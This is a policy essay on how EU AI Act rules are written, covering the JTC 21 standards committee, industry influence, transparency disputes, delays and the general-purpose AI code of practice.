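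Bills that Congress hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the new Congress could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

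## European AI standards and the code of practice

The European Union has a single AI law that covers every member country, which Congress has failed to pass for the United States. But the EU's AI Act leaves some of its hardest questions open. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to pose only an "acceptable" risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, which include privacy and freedom from discrimination, but it doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or how a company should measure it. A standards committee called JTC 21 is working out the answers for high-risk systems, and a group of independent experts wrote a code of practice for general-purpose models, like the ones behind ChatGPT.

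### How a private standard gets legal force

The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by requesting a standard. In May 2023 it asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of high-risk AI, including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21, their joint committee, set up in 2021, divides the drafting among five working groups.

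Experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers, and they settle the text by consensus. The national standards bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC hold the votes, and each has a "mirror committee" that decides its country's position. Once a draft is ready, the national bodies vote on it and run a public enquiry, in which anyone in a member country can comment. A second, formal vote normally follows.

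The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a *harmonised standard*. Companies that follow it get a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the authorities assume they meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

Companies don't have to use these standards, but most probably will, because it's the easiest way to show that they comply. For most high-risk systems, a company can do the required assessment itself. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, can follow the standard's steps for finding and reducing bias, record what it did and put the EU's CE mark on the product. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every step and people could still be harmed. Sebastian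 Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, agreed that a standard describing a process makes it harder to enforce a result.

A group that wants the standard to demand more has several chances to intervene:

| Step | Who can speak | Who decides | What an advocacy group needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's request | Groups that the Commission consults | The Commission | Staff who can answer consultations |
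| Drafting in a working group | Experts from national bodies, accredited civil-society groups and Commission observers | The working group, by consensus | Technical experts, months of meetings and money for travel |
| National mirror committee | Members of the national body | Those members, by consensus | A membership fee and an expert in each country |
| Public enquiry | Anyone in a member country | National bodies, by vote | Time to study a technical draft |
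| Commission's assessment | Commission staff, though anyone can write to them | The Commission | A legal and technical case against the text |
| Objection after citation | National governments and the European Parliament | The Commission | A sympathetic government or Parliament |

Responding to the public enquiry takes fewer resources than other ways of taking part, but the enquiry comes after the working group has agreed on a text. By then, the people who shape the first draft have usually spent months in meetings.

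### The price of a seat

EU law reserves a place in standard-setting for small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. Each has its own organisation to represent it. These organisations can join the discussions and receive EU money to do so, but they can't vote.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers. In a presentation to committee officers, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers had the resources to take part. Because national bodies cast the votes, ETUC would need an expert in each of the 34 countries to influence them all, and it doesn't have that many. It can submit a formal opinion on a draft, but it rarely does, because an opinion does little more than record its position.

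The grants are much too small to solve this. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that ETUC's grants averaged €366,000 a year for standards work on all subjects. Divided among 34 countries, that is less than €11,000 each, too little to pay for one full-time expert in most of them. ANEC, which represents consumers, gets €1.37 million a year, also for all subjects.

ANEC has used its larger budget to put experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. It has also written a checklist for judging whether a draft protects fundamental rights, which helps consumer organisations without engineers make specific comments on technical drafts. The money therefore lets ANEC take part in the drafting, but it does not give ANEC a vote.

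A multinational that has joined several national bodies can also have its employees support each other in the working group. One anonymous expert described seeing people from seven countries make nearly the same point, then realising they all had the same line manager. Hallensleben acknowledged that large companies usually have more resources than non-profits, even when non-profits mobilise everything they can.

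Time and travel costs are further barriers. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents, while some other participants had been writing standards for twenty years. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and important meetings take place across Europe. The committee held its plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 and in Winterthur, Switzerland, in October 2026.

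But a small group may not need many people if its staff have the right expertise. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the text. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the Copenhagen meeting, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). SaferAI, a French non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, attended as part of a national delegation. Joining a delegation can give a group more influence than one of the reserved places, because national delegations represent the bodies that vote. SaferAI's staff can already read a risk-management standard critically, whereas a tenants' union would have to hire someone who could.

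### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's list of 143 participants included 54 people from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and 29 in other categories. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the full membership at more than 200 and called industry's majority partly a "functional feature" of standards, which need technical input from the companies that will use them.

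A year later, by contrast, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The figure came from a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent in March 2025.

The two counts may differ because the membership changed or because the people who answered the questionnaire were not typical. Both counts could also be right. Corporate Europe Observatory counts consultants, who make up 17% of its list, with industry. If they described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, and the 29 people in other categories also counted as outside industry, the same list would show a non-industry majority of 62%. Consultants don't have to say publicly who pays them, so outsiders can't tell which label is more accurate.

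The list alone also can't prove an industry majority, because it leaves out people who don't mention the committee online. If the committee had exactly 200 members and all 57 missing people came from outside industry, companies and consultancies would account for only 39% of members, though that is an extreme assumption.

The national committees may matter more, since they decide how countries vote. Civil society's position looks weakest there, judging by a few committees that publish their members. Industry supplied more than half of the French committee, and civil society 4%. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. The British committee, which still takes part in European standards after Brexit, had two members from civil society out of 89.

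The Commission is right that the committee needs industry's expertise. It also reasonably objects to applying the strict conflict-of-interest rules that govern its own expert groups, because those rules would keep out the companies that build AI systems. Publishing who employs each expert wouldn't exclude anybody, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

The committee's code of conduct forbids participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. The Commission answered that it didn't hold a list of affiliations, that minutes and drafts were not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The legal distinction may be sound, but it means the public can see a standard only after the chance to change it has passed. The free-access ruling that grew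 out of the cigarette dispute limits campaign groups in the same way, because it covers only standards that already have legal force.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wrote in an April 2026 letter that important questions about the committee's agendas, minutes and membership were still open (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the standards bodies more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), though the Ombudsman can only recommend changes.

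### The argument over what "risk" means

The best evidence that JTC 21 doesn't simply adopt what large companies want is a dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their use of AI. Large technology companies wanted Europe to use it to meet the Act's requirement for a *quality management system*, the procedures a company follows to ensure its products comply. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject.

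Adopting the international standard would have given companies the advantage of a single set of procedures worldwide. It would also have moved much of the decision to the international committee. People who took part in both the European and international work described that committee as made up almost entirely of industry representatives, and Europe's four representative organisations have no automatic right to join it.

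Other experts objected that the standard was about the wrong kind of risk, because it deals with risks to the organisation while the AI Act deals with risks to people. Suppose a bank's lending software raises profits by €5 million but wrongly rejects thousands of borrowers, whose complaints cost the bank €1 million. The bank is still €4 million better off, so it has little reason to fix the software if it considers only its own risks. The Act requires it to address the harm to the borrowers regardless of profit.

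The objectors won. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's requirements. The committee instead wrote a European quality management standard, EN 18286. Its working group unanimously agreed on the draft in October 2025, according to ETUC.

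Civil society deserves some of the credit. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes ETUC as an active contributor to the standards on quality and risk management, and the small-business representative ran the working group that drafted them. But the available accounts don't link any specific wording change to a civil-society group, and the Commission's position is enough to explain the result. A standard the Commission won't cite gives companies no presumption of conformity, so they had little reason to keep fighting for it. By contrast, when the EU relied on ISO's tobacco committee, legislators felt they had no other test to cite.

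The victory also came after a dispute that delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected that large companies had wanted the delay.

A similar argument could arise over bias. According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, the draft on bias includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer". The provider is the company that builds the system and the deployer is the one that uses it, so a rejected job applicant is neither. An employer might be happy with software that favours people who live near the office, even if this mostly excludes one ethnic group. Because the draft uses the word "includes", the standard could also cover bias that the companies don't mind, but someone in the working group would have to insist on it.

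### Missed deadlines and shortcuts

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August. The Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. The workload was also heavy. By December 2025, the working group on risk management was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft.

In October 2025 the two bodies' technical boards adopted emergency measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then see for information and final comments. The boards also decided that any draft that passed the public enquiry vote would skip the formal vote, and the committee would address the enquiry comments on it in the next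 version of the standard.

These measures disadvantaged outsiders. A drafting group made up of active experts favours those with the resources to be active. If the committee skips the formal vote, a patients' group that raises a good objection during the enquiry may have to wait for a second edition to see it addressed, while companies use the first. Some of the committee's experts raised concerns, and its chair wrote an implementation plan meant to address them. CEN and CENELEC argued that the enquiry would remain open to everybody. That is true, but an open enquiry is less useful if comments can't change the current text.

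Haste also affected the content. To speed up the standard on risk management, the working group had set aside contributions to a catalogue of AI risks and planned to return to them in 2026. Such a catalogue is one of the easier things for a non-technical group to help write. For example, a nurses' union knows how hospital staff might misread an AI system's warning, even if none of its members can design a statistical test.

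By late October 2026 one harmonised standard, EN 18286, was in place. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, reported that the Commission had announced its citation on 19 October. Standards on risk management, transparency, human oversight, bias and cybersecurity were among those still in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. Later that month, CEN-CENELEC (2026) published a headline in which ETUC called this the "final stretch".

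The rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, were due to apply in August 2026. In May, the European Parliament and the member states postponed them to 2 December 2027 and postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the missing standards as one reason for the change.

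Companies had a fair complaint, since without the postponement they would have had to obey requirements that nobody had yet spelled out. But the postponement also meant that a committee in which industry is strong affected when the law would start to protect people, as well as how it would protect them. Slow consensus can benefit companies that are content without rules, as it did advertisers with Do Not Track, but it hurts others, particularly small firms that need a clear standard to follow. A postponed law may also be easier to weaken, as Colorado's was.

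### The Commission's power to write the rules itself

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can instead write *common specifications*, which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or their standards don't adequately address fundamental rights.

Rights groups would probably find this venue easier to use, because they wouldn't have to join 34 national bodies. The Commission would also have to consult the Act's Advisory Forum, which includes companies and civil society. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the forum elected two co-chairs in November 2026. One of them, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents non-commercial views. The forum only gives advice, but its members would know when the Commission was drafting and whom to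 talk to.

Common specifications wouldn't remove industry's influence. The Commission has far fewer technical staff than the companies. In February 2025, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. But writing a technical text is harder than criticising one, so companies would still supply much of the information, and lobbyists would follow the work to Brussels.

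Even if the Commission never used this power, a credible threat to use it could help rights groups inside the committee, much as Alastair Mactaggart's ballot initiative helped him bargain over privacy in California. A company has less reason to hold out for a weak standard if it knows the Commission will respond by writing a stricter specification.

The Commission has mostly avoided making that threat. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it wasn't planning common specifications, although it would reconsider if it judged the finished standards inadequate. In October it proposed to clarify when EU institutions can use common specifications, as part of a plan to cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the plan would also bring in other organisations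 that develop standards and make it easier for small firms to take part. Opening the process to more organisations could help civil society groups, but it could also give them more committees to cover.

### Writing the code of practice

For general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office organised a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission had not asked for harmonised standards on these models by October 2026. The code gives no presumption of conformity, but the Commission treats it as a tool comparable to harmonised standards.

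People joined the code of practice process by responding to a public call, so they didn't have to belong to a national standards body. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Independent chairs and vice-chairs then wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who supported California's SB 1047, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

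Developers had better access than anyone else. They could attend special workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs, without the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in January 2025 that the process was at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting, and that model developers would do most of the work.

The complaint about access is fair, because in a private workshop companies can argue that a requirement is impractical without anyone from a civil-rights group there to respond. But the chairs also had reason to want such meetings, since only the developers could tell them how a proposed test would fit into training a model. The comparison with JTC 21 also leaves out that the chairs wrote the code. Companies could press them to change a sentence, but couldn't send employees from seven countries to create the appearance of consensus, and no national committees had a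 vote.

### What happened to discrimination

The first draft, published in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. *Systemic risks* are the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a separate list of risks that developers might consider, and rights groups protested.

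The final code, published in July 2025, was a partial compromise. Developers of the most capable models must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they decide for themselves whether their model poses such risks.

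A developer has to check whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon, even if it thinks the answer is obviously no. But if the same model gives worse advice to people with foreign names, the developer can conclude that this isn't a systemic risk and leave it out of the detailed assessment.

There was a reasonable argument for treating the two differently. Under the Act, systemic risks are specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can also discriminate. Other parts of the Act cover discrimination when an employer or a bank uses AI. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions fundamental rights, and those rules on hiring and lending won't apply until December 2027.

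It's hard to say how much the developers' workshops contributed to the change. Companies had an obvious interest in a shorter list. The chairs may also have thought that developers would do better assessments of a few well-understood dangers than of a long list, which they would treat as paperwork.

### Who signed, and what they accepted

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The company still has to obey the Act and must show in another way that it does.

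A company that signs the safety chapter accepts duties similar to those in the frontier laws in California and New York. It must write a safety and security framework, assess its models against that framework and report serious incidents. The code gives more detail on how a company should organise itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment, under which a developer must decide who oversees a risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that the system is working. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs.

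That report analyses a single commitment in legal detail and includes a checklist for companies. The AI Office will face many similar questions as it enforces the Act, such as how to interpret a "healthy risk culture". Specialists in AI governance can keep influencing the code long after the drafting ends by supplying those interpretations. Most membership organisations would find it difficult to assign anyone to such work.

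### Why catastrophic-risk experts had an advantage

The code's process suited groups concerned with catastrophic risk. Some of their experts have spent years studying how developers should test dangerous models, and the chairs needed that knowledge. A small group could also follow the whole process without opening an office in another country, because there was only one text and it went from first draft to final version in less than a year.

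JTC 21 makes much less use of these strengths. Its standards have to work for thousands of companies selling many kinds of product, and most of the dangers are specific to settings such as hospitals, schools or workplaces. Knowing how a frontier model might deceive its developers doesn't help much in writing a standard for exam-marking software. Catastrophic-risk groups can still take part, as SaferAI does, but they would have to spend years on a subject that isn't their main concern.

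JTC 21 covers the subjects rights groups care about most, but taking part is expensive and the votes are in national committees where they have few seats. The code was cheaper to join, but its final text made their main concern partly optional. Rights groups still took part in both. Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children online, are active in JTC 21, and the Commission says that such groups take part in far greater numbers than in other product-safety work.

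Labour and consumer groups have a legal right to take part in JTC 21's discussions and public money to pay for it, which they lack in most American debates about AI. ETUC has led the task group on inclusiveness since January 2023 and publishes the newsletter about the committee's work for outsiders, which had about 500 subscribers by early 2026. The newsletter makes the committee easier to follow, but leading the task group doesn't give ETUC a vote.

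The same division appears in the bodies that now advise on enforcing the Act. Rights groups sit on the Advisory Forum and share its leadership with business. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel, a separate group of independent experts that can warn the AI Office about dangerous models, and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. Both have worked for years on the risks of advanced AI.

The panel may soon matter more than the drafting did. Most of the Act's enforcement began in August 2026, and by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. That would also include the high-risk rules, which still lack most of their standards.
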